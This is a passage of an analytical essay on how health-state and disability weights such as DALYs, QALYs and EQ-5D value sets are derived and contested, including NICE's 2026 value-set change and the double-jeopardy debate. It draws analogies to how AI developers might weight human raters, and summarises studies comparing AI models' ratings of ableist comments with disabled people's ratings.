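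Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and colleagues, who coordinated a European project on disability weights, defended the DALY in a letter to the same journal. They wrote that disability weights are meant to compare how severe conditions are and do not imply that disabled people's lives are worth less. They argued that a measure that ignored severity would show no benefit from preventing or curing a disability, and that this would discriminate against disabled people. But they accepted that the two forms of the person trade-off are different questions and need not produce the same value. They thereby conceded the main point, because it means a respondent can value lives equally and also value cures without being inconsistent. Arnesen and Nord replied that Christopher Murray, the DALY's chief designer, had by then proposed a new approach himself.

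### From ten experts to 60,000 members of the public

The Global Burden of Disease study of 2010 replaced the panel with members of the general public and asked them a different question. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) reports surveys of 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and of another 16,328 through a website. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people and said which of them was healthier. Each person in the household surveys judged 15 pairs. Most people can answer this question without much schooling, and it does not require them to decide whose life to extend.

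The researchers fitted a probit model, which resembles Bradley-Terry but uses the normal curve to turn differences between scores into probabilities. This gave each of 220 states a score, again without a position for death. To find one, they asked some web respondents about a subset of 30 states. These questions compared the overall health benefits of programmes that save lives with those of programmes that prevent illness. The researchers then fitted a straight line between the scores and

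ln(d / (1 − d)),

where d is the disability weight, and used the line to convert all the scores. A weight calculated in this way always lies between 0 and 1, so a DALY cannot represent a state as worse than being dead.

A variant of the person trade-off therefore still sets the scale, although respondents now compare health benefits instead of choosing whose life to extend. The household surveys did not include these questions, and 93% of the web respondents had higher education. This limits the study's best-known finding, which is that each survey's scores correlated with the pooled scores at 0.9 or more, except in Bangladesh (0.75). Salomon and colleagues saw this as strong evidence that people in very different societies share a view of what good health is, but they acknowledged that they could not tell whether people in different countries make similar trade-offs between illness and death.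 Those trade-offs determine how many cures are worth as much as saving a life.

Comparing pairs also has a weakness that chatbot developers will recognise, which is that it infers how far apart two states are from how often people agree on which is healthier. Nearly everyone would say that a person with migraine is healthier than a person with migraine and slightly poor hearing. The model would treat this agreement as a sign of a large gap, although slightly poor hearing is a small problem. Drawing pairs at random from 220 mostly unrelated states makes these easy comparisons rarer but doesn't remove them, since the list includes mild, moderate and severe forms of many conditions.

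Many weights changed greatly between the two systems. The disability weight for blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.20 and that for infertility from 0.18 to 0.01, while the weight for untreated epilepsy rose from 0.15 to 0.42 and that for acute low back pain from 0.06 to 0.27. Salomon and colleagues think the weight for blindness fell partly because they asked about health rather than general wellbeing. Wording may explain other results. Opioid dependence received a weight of 0.64, and the descriptions of drug dependence named drug use as the cause of the problems, which may have prompted moral disapproval. Profound deafness received a weight of only 0.03, and its description left out anxiety and depression.

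A further survey added 30,660 people from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* combined their answers with the earlier ones, for a total of 60,890 respondents. Weights for the states common to both rounds correlated at 0.992, but this is less impressive than it sounds because both sets of weights used the earlier answers. Some weights, including those for hearing loss, changed substantially where the researchers had rewritten the descriptions. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, which leads the Global Burden of Disease study, publishes the current weights on its website.

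Two sets of weights can also correlate strongly even when individual weights differ widely. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* repeated the exercise with 37,318 people in Japan. The results correlated strongly with the global weights, yet for 55 of the 226 comparable states one weight was more than twice the other. Such differences matter much more to someone who multiplies the weights by years and adds up the results than to someone who only wants to know which of two conditions is worse.

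### Same people, different methods

Some of the variation between studies comes from differences between respondents. Schwarzinger, Stouthard and colleagues (2003), in *Cross-national agreement on disability weights*, avoided this by asking the same people three kinds of question. The 232 participants, in England, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, were health professionals, mostly doctors, and other people with an academic background. They discussed the conditions in small groups and could revise their answers at the end. The table shows the average disability weights, on a scale where 0 is full health.

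| Condition | Visual scale | Time trade-off | Person trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic low back pain | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Severe asthma | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Stroke with moderate lasting impairments | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Severe depression | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Quadriplegia | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The visual scale ended at the worst imaginable health rather than death, so its numbers are not strictly comparable with the others. Scores on such a scale also shift with the range of conditions that people rate together. The other two columns use death as a reference point but still disagree. Under the time trade-off, relieving about nine people of back pain for a year is worth as much as one extra year of healthy life, compared with about 36 people under the person trade-off.

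Participants in different countries ranked the conditions in nearly the same order whichever method they used. The weights differed most between countries with the person trade-off, which gave the stroke an average disability weight of 0.41 in England and 0.04 in Sweden. The time trade-off gave 0.43 and 0.30.

Damschroder and colleagues looked for the reason by asking 64 Americans to think aloud. One group of 22 first made a time trade-off about paraplegia, and later a person trade-off between saving the lives of previously healthy people and saving the lives of people with paraplegia. The first answer should predict the second. If 40 healthy years are as good as 50 years with paraplegia, the weight is 0.8, and saving 100 healthy people should be as good as saving 100/0.8 = 125 people with paraplegia. But the person trade-off made people think about different things. When answering it, 68%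 of the group mentioned considerations such as equality and avoiding discrimination, compared with only 5% in the time trade-off. These considerations were less common among participants whose choices involved a cure. The researchers excluded two people who objected to the questions, one of whom compared the person trade-off to deciding whether to love a child with big ears more than a child with small ears.

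The person trade-off thus measures what people think is fair as well as how bad they think a condition is. Economists who favour it see this as its advantage, because a health service has to choose between people. But a weight that includes fairness between patients can go wrong as a description of a single patient's life. *QALYs, Person Trade-Offs, and the Pareto Principle* shows that QALYs calculated with such weights generally violate the Pareto principle, that society should rank an option higher if everybody prefers it.

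Suppose everyone would value a year of their own life with paraplegia at 0.8 of a healthy year, but out of fairness regards saving 105 people with paraplegia as equal to saving 100 healthy people. The person trade-off then gives a weight of 100/105, or about 0.95. At that weight, ten years with paraplegia count as 9.5 QALYs, more than nine years in full health. Yet everyone would choose the nine healthy years for themselves, because they value ten years with paraplegia the same as eight healthy years. An AI developer could make the same mistake by asking raters which users deserve priority and then using the answers to measure how much those users have at stake.

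### Why dead is 0 and full health is 1 for everyone

All these methods put different people's answers on one scale, but none of them measures how much a healthy year is worth to one person compared with another. Write aᵢ for the value to person i of a year in full health, in some unit of welfare that applies to everyone, and wᵢ for that person's weight for an illness. If x healthy years are as good to them as t years with the illness, then

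aᵢ × x = aᵢ × wᵢ × t.

The aᵢ cancels, leaving wᵢ = x/t, and it cancels in the standard gamble too. So someone who loves life and someone who gets little out of it can give identical answers to every question, and a larger sample would not reveal the difference. By convention, health economists set dead at 0 and full health at 1 for everyone, which amounts to setting every aᵢ at 1, though no survey has found this to be true.

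Suppose two people each give an illness a weight of 0.8. Curing either of them for a year yields 0.2 QALYs, even if a healthy year is worth 1.5 units of welfare to the first person and 0.5 to the second. In that case, the first person gains 0.3 units of welfare and the second gains only 0.1.

The convention supplies the common unit that Harsanyi's theorem lacks. It is also far more plausible than the Borda count's assumption that chatbot answers span the same range for every rater, because being dead and being in full health mean roughly the same thing for everyone.

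The convention also affects whose answers count most in a value set. Suppose one of three survey respondents thinks that severe pain takes 0.8 off the value of a year and that being unable to walk takes off 0.4. The other two put the losses at 0.05 for pain and 0.10 for being unable to walk. The average loss is 0.3 for pain and 0.2 for being unable to walk, so pain is ranked as the worse problem even though two of the three respondents disagree. This ranking may be right if the first respondent would suffer much more than the others. But she may instead give up years more readily because she cares less about living longer, and that would give her more influence over the weights that apply to everyone.

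One alternative is to rescale each person's values to the same range before averaging them, which philosophers and economists call relative utilitarianism. In this example, being unable to walk would become the worse problem. In *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health*, Schneider lists work with Ben van Hout and John Brazier that applies a relative utilitarian method to health surveys. Rescaling prevents people with extreme answers from dominating, but it relies on another convention, that everyone's range is equally wide.

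Defenders of the usual scale can appeal to equality. If analysts estimated aᵢ, a health service might spend more on people whose money, friends or cheerful temperament make their healthy years more enjoyable, and less on people who are already lonely or poor. Setting the value of a healthy year at 1 for everyone prevents this. It also lets a health service compare a hepatitis treatment with a measles vaccination programme, an example from Turner and colleagues, without first settling whose life is going better.

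Many health economists say that the QALY was never supposed to measure welfare. In this view, known as extra-welfarism, a health service exists to produce health, regardless of how much people enjoy it. A year of full health is then, by definition, the same amount of health for everyone.

People who object to the convention point out that a healthy year may be worth more to some people than to others, for reasons that have nothing to do with privilege. A mother with young children may want the next five years far more than she would want five years at another time in her life. A health service may be acting fairly when it counts her years the same as anyone else's, but that does not show that she has only as much to lose as anyone else.

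The extra-welfarist defence is less useful to an AI developer who wants to weight raters by their stakes, because a stake is a difference in welfare. The surveys can show that respondents think severe pain removes a large share of a healthy year's value. To conclude that a pain patient has ten times as much at stake as a casual user, the developer must also assume that a healthy year is worth the same to both. The developer could defend that assumption as a fair way to treat people, but the surveys are not evidence for it.

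## Whose answers set the weights: the public, patients or disabled people

Health-state weights also depend on who answers the survey, and most respondents have never lived in the states they value. *How Far Have We Come With EQ-5D-5L Value Sets?*, a review of research up to May 2025, found 51 studies that produced value sets for the current EQ-5D. Of these, 46 surveyed the general population and five surveyed patients with a particular condition, such as cancer or diabetes. An AI developer recruiting raters faces a similar choice between a cross-section of the public and the people most affected by the model's answers.

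### Why agencies ask the public

In the evidence review for its new weights, NICE (2026) restates its rule that a value set should come from a representative sample of the UK population. Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency is an exception, preferring values from people who live with the condition.

The usual defence of asking the public is that taxpayers fund the health service, so their views about which health problems matter should guide its spending. Members of the public are also possible future patients. Someone who doesn't know whether she will develop arthritis or depression has reason to want a sensible division of the budget between them, whereas a person with arthritis has reason to favour spending on arthritis. *Health outcomes in economic evaluation* (2011) mentions this worry about patients' self-interest and the opposite worry that the public may overlook how patients adapt.

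Self-interest could bias a patient's answers in either direction. A patient hoping for a cure would gain by describing the condition as terrible, because a low weight makes the cure worth more QALYs, while a patient hoping for a life-prolonging drug would gain by describing the same condition as mild.

Patients' stakes still count in the decision when the survey leaves patients out. The public's answers determine how much a year with severe pain is worth, and patients' own questionnaires then determine how many QALYs a painkiller gives them. Health economists separate the people who judge the size of a loss from the people who suffer it. RLHF merges these roles, because a rater's click both reports a judgement and pushes the model towards the rater's preference.

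Lundberg, who is disabled, rejects the taxpayer argument in *Disability and Health State Utility Values*. Lundberg argues that health care also aims to reduce inequalities and help the people in most need, and that a majority's picture of a minority's life is an unreliable guide to doing that. Researchers would not normally study one group's experiences by interviewing another.

Representative sampling does little to answer this objection. Rowen and colleagues interviewed 1,200 people for the new UK value set, so two or three of them would have a condition that affects one adult in 500. Patients helped to plan the study and interpret its results, but the weights came from the public's answers.

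Lundberg also points out that valuation surveys do not distinguish the effects of an impairment from the effects of physical and social barriers. A respondent who imagines being unable to walk may be thinking of stairs and unsympathetic employers. If so, the low weight makes medical treatment look like the remedy when a ramp might do more. Disabled people face the same barriers, so asking them instead would not remove this problem.

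### How far patients and the public differ

*Mind the gap* (Peeters 2011) combined 30 studies that had asked both patients and other people to value states of health directly. Patients gave somewhat higher values, by an average of 0.05 with the time trade-off and 0.04 on a visual scale, but there was no clear gap with the standard gamble. The meta-analysis left out mental illness, so these figures don't cover conditions such as depression.

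Five years earlier, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences* (Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues, 2006) had reported average gaps of about zero between the two groups, based on 78 estimates from 33 articles. It concluded that health services could use either group's values. Peeters suggests that newer studies may explain part of the disagreement, and that the earlier analysis may have erred by treating several estimates from the same study as independent.

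Peeters's averages combine two kinds of comparison. In most of the studies, patients and the public valued the same written description, and the time trade-off gap was only 0.02. In three studies, the patients valued their own current health, and the gap was 0.24. Dolders and colleagues had analysed the two kinds separately and found no significant gap in either. Three studies are too few to settle the size of the gap, and Peeters asks for more research before anyone draws conclusions from them.

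A gap of 0.24 would have large effects on spending. Suppose the public gives a chronic illness a weight of 0.60 and patients give it 0.84. A cure yields 0.40 QALYs a year by the public's weight but only 0.16 by the patients', so using the patients' weight makes its cost per QALY two and a half times as high. The cost per QALY of a drug that prolongs life with the illness falls by 29%, because each extra year counts as 0.84 QALYs instead of 0.60. Using patients' values would therefore help some patients and harm others who have the same illness. With the average gap of 0.05, the cost per QALY of a cure would rise by only 14%.

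The survey method may produce some of the gap. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, thought the method a more likely explanation than a real difference in how patients and healthy people think. Peeters mentions loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. A patient valuing her own health in a time trade-off has to consider giving up years she already has. She may refuse because that feels like a loss, even if the illness troubles her a great deal.

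### Adaptation and ignorance

If patients really do rate their lives higher than the public would, the two main explanations suggest opposite corrections. One is that patients have adapted to the condition and expect less, so their answers understate what they have lost. The other is that the public doesn't know what living with the condition is like and overstates how bad it is.

A study of kidney dialysis supports the first explanation. *Sensitivity and perspective in the valuation of health status: whose values count?* compared patients on four types of dialysis. When the researchers converted the patients' EQ-5D answers with the public's weights, the scores separated the four groups in line with doctors' impressions, but the patients' valuations of their own health did not. If one type of dialysis left people in worse health, a health service that relied on patients' own valuations would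 miss it. However, the researchers judged accuracy by the doctors' impressions, and doctors, like the public, see the illness from outside.

People who imagine an illness tend to make two predictable mistakes. They think about becoming ill, when the shock is greatest, and forget that most of the years with the illness come later. Someone imagining blindness may picture the first week without sight, whereas someone who has been blind for 20 years is describing an ordinary day. They also focus on what the illness would stop them from doing and overlook what would stay the same.

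Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) named this mismatch in *The Disability Paradox*. They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent, far more than outside observers would have expected. The interviews suggested that quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on a person's relationships and surroundings, both for people who rated their lives as poor and for those who rated them highly.

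The 54.3% figure has been cited for years, though it comes from one set of interviews. Nearly half of those respondents did not describe their lives as good, so a health service could not infer from the figure that disability makes no difference to welfare. Lundberg notes that disabled people are commonly said to rate their lives higher than others expect, but that this is true only for some groups and some aspects of life.

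Other critics object to the word "paradox". In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the view that physical disability makes a person different but does not by itself make them worse off. On that view, it is unsurprising when disabled people say that their lives go well, and an observer who dismisses their answers as adaptation is assuming what needs proof. Economists who worry about adaptation also have a serious argument, which Amartya Sen made about poverty. People deprived for a long time may learn to be content with little, and a government that relied on their contentment would have no reason to help them.

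"Adaptation" covers several kinds of change, which should affect a weight differently. A man who loses his sight may learn to read Braille, which makes his life better than it was at first. He may give up painting and take up music, which is also an improvement if he comes to care about music as much. Or he may stop hoping for things he still has reason to want. A higher valuation is accurate in the first two cases but conceals a loss in the third, and a time trade-off would produce the same number for all three.

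The public and patients may also both be right, because they may be answering different questions. Becoming paralysed involves months of grief and relearning that someone paralysed for ten years has already been through. The public's lower rating of life with paralysis may therefore be a fair basis for valuing the prevention of an injury, and patients' higher rating a fair basis for valuing the cure of a long-standing one. If so, a single weight for paralysis cannot be accurate for both purposes.

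### NICE's change of weights

NICE's change of value set shows how much can depend on new answers from the public. The old UK weights came from interviews in 1993. Rowen and colleagues based the new weights on recent interviews, 92% of them by video call, and NICE adopted the new weights in August 2026 through an interim methods statement.

NICE argued that the old answers no longer described what the British public wants, because medicine, the population and awareness of illness had changed. The new value set gives more weight to anxiety and depression and to the ability to carry on with usual activities. OHE reports that it gives less weight to mobility and self-care.

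Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past decisions using the new weights. The table gives the median change in cost per QALY.

| Type of drug | Decisions | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 17 | −12% |
| Other drugs that prolong life | 11 | −9% |
| Other drugs that do not prolong life | 11 | +59% |

All 17 cancer drugs became better value. The 11 drugs in the last row, which include treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis and severe eczema, all became worse value. If a migraine drug cost £30,000 per QALY under the old weights, a 59% rise would take it to about £47,700, well above NICE's usual limit of £35,000. The manufacturer would have to cut the extra cost by about 27% to meet that limit.

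NICE warns that 11 decisions are too few to predict the effect on other drugs, but it expects little harm to patients' access to treatment. Most of these drugs yield very small QALY gains, so a small price cut can reduce the cost per QALY substantially, and NICE says confidential commercial data support its expectation. But Lamb reports that the industry's check of 71 appraisals found that patients could lose access to some medicines or face new restrictions. The companies behind that check would have to pay for any price cuts, and outsiders cannot examine NICE's confidential data.

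The shift cannot be attributed to changed public values alone. The old questionnaire had three severity levels for each area instead of five, and some of the wording was different. The worst answer on mobility used to be "confined to bed" and is now "unable to walk about", which is less severe. This change alone could make mobility seem less important to the public than it was in 1993. The surveys also differed in how they handled states worse than being dead, and different generations answered them.

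The formulas also differ. According to Biz and colleagues, the old formula took an extra 0.269 off the value of any state with an "extreme" problem in at least one area, which affected 211 of the 243 possible states. A drug that moved a patient's only extreme problem to the middle level therefore gained 0.269 on top of the value of the improvement in that area. Biz and colleagues also found pairs of states whose order differs between the two value sets, so the same change in health can count as an improvement under one and a deterioration under the other.

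Researchers could isolate the effect of changed values only by repeating the old survey today with the same questionnaire and methods. NICE cites research from other countries in which older and newer value sets differ substantially. That makes some real change in Britain plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the 59% comes from that change. Similarly, AI developers who replace their raters and redesign the rating screen at the same time may not be able to tell how much each change affected the ratings.

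OHE also points out that the public's answers to different questions can conflict. Valuation surveys ask people about their own health, and weights based on the new answers favour drugs that prolong life. But when researchers ask how a health service should treat people near the end of life, many respondents put improving quality of life ahead of prolonging it.

### NICE's equality assessment

In the equality assessment accompanying its proposal, *Modular update* (2026), NICE acknowledged that the change would likely have a "disproportionate adverse impact" on disabled people whose treatments do not prolong life. Its staff reviewed 214 recent appraisals and found that 39 were of drugs that do not prolong life. These drugs treat conditions such as multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis, all of which can count as disabilities under British law. They also treat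 conditions that are more common in women, such as endometriosis, or in people of African-Caribbean background, such as hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease.

Some disabled people also gain from the change. Cancer drugs became better value, and anyone with cancer automatically counts as disabled under the Equality Act 2010. The change therefore shifts priority among disabled people as well as between disabled and non-disabled people.

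NICE accepted that the change could lead to indirect discrimination, which happens when a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a disadvantage. British law permits this if the organisation can justify it. NICE argued that the new value set measures health benefits more accurately and applies equally to every treatment. The point about equal application adds little, because indirect discrimination always involves a rule that applies equally. The justification therefore depends on accuracy, which is judged against the public's preferences. A critic who thinks the public misjudges life with multiple sclerosis would not accept that standard.

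NICE's remedies do not change the weights. It promised to train its committees to recognise the groups that may lose out and to remind them of the discretion they already have. Committees can accept a higher cost per QALY for a treatment that reduces health inequalities, use another questionnaire if there is evidence that the EQ-5D misses what matters in a condition, or recommend a treatment for some groups only. NICE's extra weight for severe illness gives little further protection, although the new values changed that weight in only two of 57 decisions.

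These remedies depend on a committee noticing the problem and choosing to act. NICE concedes that it cannot identify every affected group in advance, because nobody knows whether a new drug prolongs life until it has been evaluated.

Using patients' own values might not have avoided the harm. Patients tend to give their own health higher values than the public does, and higher values for poor health would reduce the measured benefit of relieving it, just as the new value set does. Someone with multiple sclerosis who says her life is good may be right, but her answer lowers the measured benefit of a drug that would improve it.

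### When disabled people judge AI

Similar disagreements appear when disabled people and AI models judge the same material. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2025), Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha collected 200 social media comments directed at disabled people. They asked AI models, including chatbots and the classifiers that websites use to detect abuse, to score how toxic and how ableist each comment was and to explain the scores. The researchers then asked 190 people to rate the comments and assess the chatbots' explanations.

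The models rated the comments as less toxic than disabled participants did, and their scores for ableism were inconsistent. Their explanations missed nuances, made wrong assumptions and often came across as judgemental. A developer who used these models in place of disabled raters would build the underestimate of toxicity into any system trained on the labels.

Phutane and Vashistha extended the comparison to India in *Disability Across Cultures* (2025). They translated ableist comments into Hindi and compared harm ratings from four American and four Indian language models with those of 175 disabled people in the United States and India. The American models overestimated the harm and the Indian models underestimated it. All eight rated the comments as less harmful in Hindi than in English. Participants in India gave more attention to the speaker's intentions and relationship with the person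 addressed, and many wanted to educate the speaker.

Giving every disabled rater the same larger influence weight would not address this second result. If most of the disabled raters lived in the United States, the model would follow American disabled people's judgements more closely in India too. Value sets are country-specific for the same reason, since people in different cultures see health states differently.

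Neither study trained a model on disabled people's ratings, so they do not show how much a larger influence weight would improve a model. They do make a good case for disabled people's authority on whether a comment demeans them, because that depends partly on how they experience it, which an outsider can only estimate.

That authority is weaker where an answer can feel helpful and still be wrong. In a small 2024 study, *It's the Only Thing I Can Trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues asked 11 autistic people to take their own work difficulties to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and to a human helper whose identity the researchers disguised. The participants strongly preferred the chatbot. A coach who specialises in supporting autistic jobseekers thought some of its advice was questionable. The coach may have misjudged what autistic workers need, as non-disabled experts often have. But the participants'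 preference does not show that the advice would have worked, and they would have had to live with the results.

### Better witnesses and people with more at stake

There are two reasons to give affected people more influence over a model. Their judgements may be more likely to be correct, or they may have more at stake because the model's behaviour affects their welfare more. The two often go together, and either could justify the same weight.

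Take the painkiller question again, where 45 of 50 patients preferred answer A and 570 of 950 casual users preferred answer B. Suppose now that one answer is simply correct and every rater is trying to identify it. If the raters judge independently, and neither answer is more likely to be correct beforehand, the best way to combine their votes is to give each rater a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the rater is right. A rater who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, one who is right 80% of the time gets 1.39, and one who is guessing gets 0.

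As before, A wins if a patient's vote counts more than 4.75 times as much as a casual user's. If casual users are right 60% of the time, patients have to be right at least 87% of the time for A to win. If patients are right 80% of the time, their votes count only 3.4 times as much, and B wins. Under the earlier assumption that raters choose whatever is better for themselves, a multiplier of 4.75 meant that patients had 4.75 times as much at stake.

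Patients' knowledge and their stakes are separate reasons to give their answers more weight, and one can change without the other. If the developer clearly explains dosing intervals and what untreated pain is like, casual users make fewer mistakes and the patients' advantage as witnesses shrinks, but the patients' stakes stay the same. A patient who began the drug yesterday knows little about it despite having a great deal at stake, so a retired pain nurse with nothing at stake may be a far better witness.

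The number of patients affects the evidence they provide and their total stake differently. If patients tend to share a misconception about a drug, 1,000 of them may provide hardly more evidence about it than 50, even though 1,000 patients have 20 times as much at stake as 50 with the same condition.

An AI developer can test whether some groups of people answer more reliably than others. Where the right answer is known, or later outcomes show which advice was sound, the developer can measure how often each group is right on each subject. The test does not assume that a patient's welfare counts for more than someone else's or that she has more to gain. It cannot be used for a question such as how good life with paraplegia is, because patients and the public disagree about what the right answer would be.

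High stakes can also make people's answers less reliable. Health economists have worried for decades that patients' interests might bias their valuations, and many treat this as a reason to ask the public instead. A developer who weights raters by their stakes gives the most influence to the people with the strongest motive to exaggerate. NICE avoids that problem by having the public set the weights, which it then applies to patients' gains. A developer could likewise ask one group to judge how serious a bad answer would be for another.

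Multiplying the accuracy weight by the stakes weight would usually be a mistake. Accuracy matters when raters disagree about which answer is correct, and stakes matter when an answer that is better for one group is worse for another. If casual users prefer B because they misunderstand the drug, the developer should listen to whoever understands it. But casual users may understand the drug and still prefer B because they fear that answer A would encourage a teenager in their house to take the tablets. The developer then has to compare the patients' pain with the teenager's risk, and the patients' expertise is not enough to decide between them.

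## Does the metric discriminate against disabled people, and can it be repaired?

Even if the public, patients and disabled people all agreed on how good life with a particular disability is, a health service that used their answer to compare treatments would still value an extra year of a disabled person's life less than an extra year of a healthy person's. Critics call this discrimination, and American law now restricts the use of QALYs in some public programmes for that reason. An AI developer who gave people influence according to how much they stand to gain would face the same accusation.

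### Why an added year counts for less

A treatment can lengthen a life, improve it, or do both. Let s be the chance that a patient is alive in a given year with existing care, and q the weight of their health in that year. Let S and Q be the same two numbers with a new treatment. Rearranging the formula that Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024) give in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* yields

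ΔQALY = Σ [(S − s) × Q + s × (Q − q)],

where Σ means adding up over the years. The first term covers added life and multiplies it by the patient's health-state weight. The second covers better health in years that the patient would have lived through anyway.

The objection concerns the first term. In *Healthcare Allocation Without Disability Discrimination*, John, Millum and Wasserman assume a weight of 0.55 for paraplegia. Keeping someone with paraplegia alive then yields 0.55 QALYs a year, and curing the paraplegia yields 0.45. These figures always add to 1, so raising the weight only shifts the disadvantage from life-extending treatments to cures, as happened with NICE's new value set.

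Disabled patients can gain far fewer QALYs than others from the same added years of life. *QALYs and ambulatory status* (2022), a review of research on people who cannot walk, reports that one UK value set gave a weight of only 0.336 to someone with no other health problem. Ten added years would count as 3.4 QALYs for that person and 10 for someone in full health. A £100,000 treatment that provided those years would cost about £29,800 per QALY for the first patient and £10,000 for the second. Schneider adds that even patients whose state has a negative weight usually consider their lives well worth living.

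### Double jeopardy

The best-known form of the objection comes from the philosopher John Harris, in *QALYfying the value of life* (1987). Harris accepted the use of QALYs to choose between treatments for the same patient, but argued that a health service can't decide whose life to save from people's preferences about their own lives. Someone who would rather have one healthy year than three years in severe discomfort should get the treatment that offers the healthy year. But she has not agreed to die so that a stranger can have a healthy year in place of her three bad ones.

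Harris imagines seven patients who will all die without treatment. Six of them can gain one year each. The seventh, George, can gain seven years, but his operation costs five times as much. A hospital that can afford only five of the cheaper operations can add seven years of life by treating George or five by treating five of the others. Maximising QALYs would mean treating George. Harris would save the larger number of people, because each of them loses everything by dying, and would make an exception only for remissions so short that they may not be worth having.

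Harris calls the result double jeopardy when the patient is disabled. A first misfortune leaves someone with a poor quality of life, and when she needs life-saving treatment, "along come QALYs and finish her off". Harris's example is weaker than his argument. It compares an accident victim who would survive with paraplegia to a patient who would have about five healthy years. If a year with paraplegia is weighted at 0.55, the accident victim gains more QALYs if he lives for more than about nine years. The objection is clearest when both patients would live equally long. If each could gain 20 years, treatment would yield 20 QALYs for the healthy patient and 11 for the patient with paraplegia, so a hospital that maximized QALYs would always save the healthy patient.

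Peter Singer and three colleagues defended the QALY in 1995. *QALYs and the original position*, a set of Pomona College course notes, describes their reply. They pointed out that treatments that improve quality of life usually favour people in poor health, who have more room for improvement. For life-saving treatment, they asked what self-interested people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which patient they would be. They thought such people would want to save whoever had the most to gain from surviving.

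The course notes add a calculation that Singer and colleagues did not make. One heart is available for Otto, who would live for 20 years with it, and Richard, who would live for 38. Someone with an even chance of being either man can expect 0.5 × 38 = 19 years if Richard always gets the heart, and 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 38 = 14.5 years if a coin toss decides. The same reasoning applies to disability. Suppose both patients would live for 20 years, but one has a quality weight of 1 and the other, who is disabled, has a weight of 0.55. Always saving the patient without the disability gives an expected 10 QALYs, and tossing a coin gives 7.75.

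Harris replied in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance* (1995) that the QALY was still open to the charge. He argued that everyone has an equal interest in continuing to live, so a person behind the veil has no reason to prefer one survivor to the other. Harris also pointed out that John Rawls, who made the veil famous, expected people behind it to choose the rule with the least bad worst outcome. That approach can't settle who gets the heart, because one man dies either way, but it supports Harris's separate complaint that QALYs can favour hip replacements over kidney dialysis. Pomona College notes that the worst outcome is death if hips come first and a bad hip if dialysis comes first.

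Much of the dispute depends on whether a lower health-state weight means a weaker interest in staying alive. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* (Nielsen, 2025) discusses the philosopher Frances Kamm's argument that it need not. A woman whose only alternative to death is life at half of full health may reasonably spend and suffer as much to stay alive as she would for full health. She might also risk her life for a chance of a complete cure. Her weight of 0.5 therefore describes how she compares living at half health with living in full health, and doesn't determine how her survival compares with anyone else's.

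Surveys cannot settle that comparison, because health economists set a healthy year at 1 for everyone by convention. They could instead set each person's continued life at 1. This woman's survival would then count the same as anyone's, and a year of full health would count as 2 for her. That scale fits her answers equally well.

Defenders of the QALY can also distinguish how good a life is for the person living it from how much that person matters. A doctor who gives the last dose of a drug to the patient it would help most has not judged the other patient less important. This reasonably answers the accusation of disrespect, but the QALY's defenders did not always keep to this distinction. *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*, their rejoinder to Harris, says that the QALY approach implicitly assumes that not all lives are of equal value.

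### Direct and indirect discrimination

A hospital that refused heart transplants to wheelchair users would discriminate directly, by treating people worse explicitly because of their disability. The QALY formula does not mention disability, so critics usually call it indirectly discriminatory. Nielsen defines indirect discrimination as imposing disadvantages on a group that are out of proportion to the benefits for others. To call a use of QALYs discriminatory in this sense, a critic has to compare what disabled people lose with the extra health that others gain.

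Nielsen's example has two treatments, each of which would prolong the lives of ten people. The first group contains one disabled person and the second contains five. Disabled patients gain 15 years at a weight of 0.8, while the others gain 20 years in full health. The totals are

first group: 9 × 20 + 1 × 15 × 0.8 = 192 QALYs

second group: 5 × 20 + 5 × 15 × 0.8 = 160 QALYs.

Of the 32-QALY difference between the groups, 20 QALYs come from shorter lives and 12 from the lower quality-of-life weight. Nielsen argues that a health service is more justified in considering the difference in lifespan than the difference in quality of life.

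Health services seldom face a choice like this one. They usually compare two treatments for the same condition in the same patients, rely on averages, and then offer an approved treatment to everyone with the condition. The philosopher Greg Bognar concludes that critics show only how cost-effectiveness analysis could discriminate, not that it does. Nielsen thinks this conclusion is too hasty, because an agency may still give low priority to medicines for conditions that mostly affect disabled people. *QALYs and ambulatory status* makes a similar point about NICE. The agency would be unlikely to fund a drug only for the patients who can walk, but if a condition leaves most patients unable to walk, a drug that keeps them alive will yield few QALYs on average.

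### Two studies that point in opposite directions

Ma, Neumann and colleagues tested the charge of discrimination in *Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?* (2026). They constructed five scenarios in which a treatment changed the survival or quality of life of disabled and non-disabled patients by different amounts. They then searched a registry of cost-effectiveness analyses for real cases in rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. In 9 of the 11 analyses they found, the disabled patients gained more QALYs, had a lower cost per QALY, or had a treatment that was both cheaper and better than the alternative.

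Which group the QALY favours depends on the treatment. A drug that raises disabled patients' quality of life from 0.4 to 0.6 and other patients' from 0.8 to 0.9 yields twice as many QALYs a year for each disabled patient. If a drug instead gives everyone two more years without improving their health, each disabled patient gains 0.8 QALYs and each of the others gains 1.6. Harris's critics and supporters could both accept these calculations.

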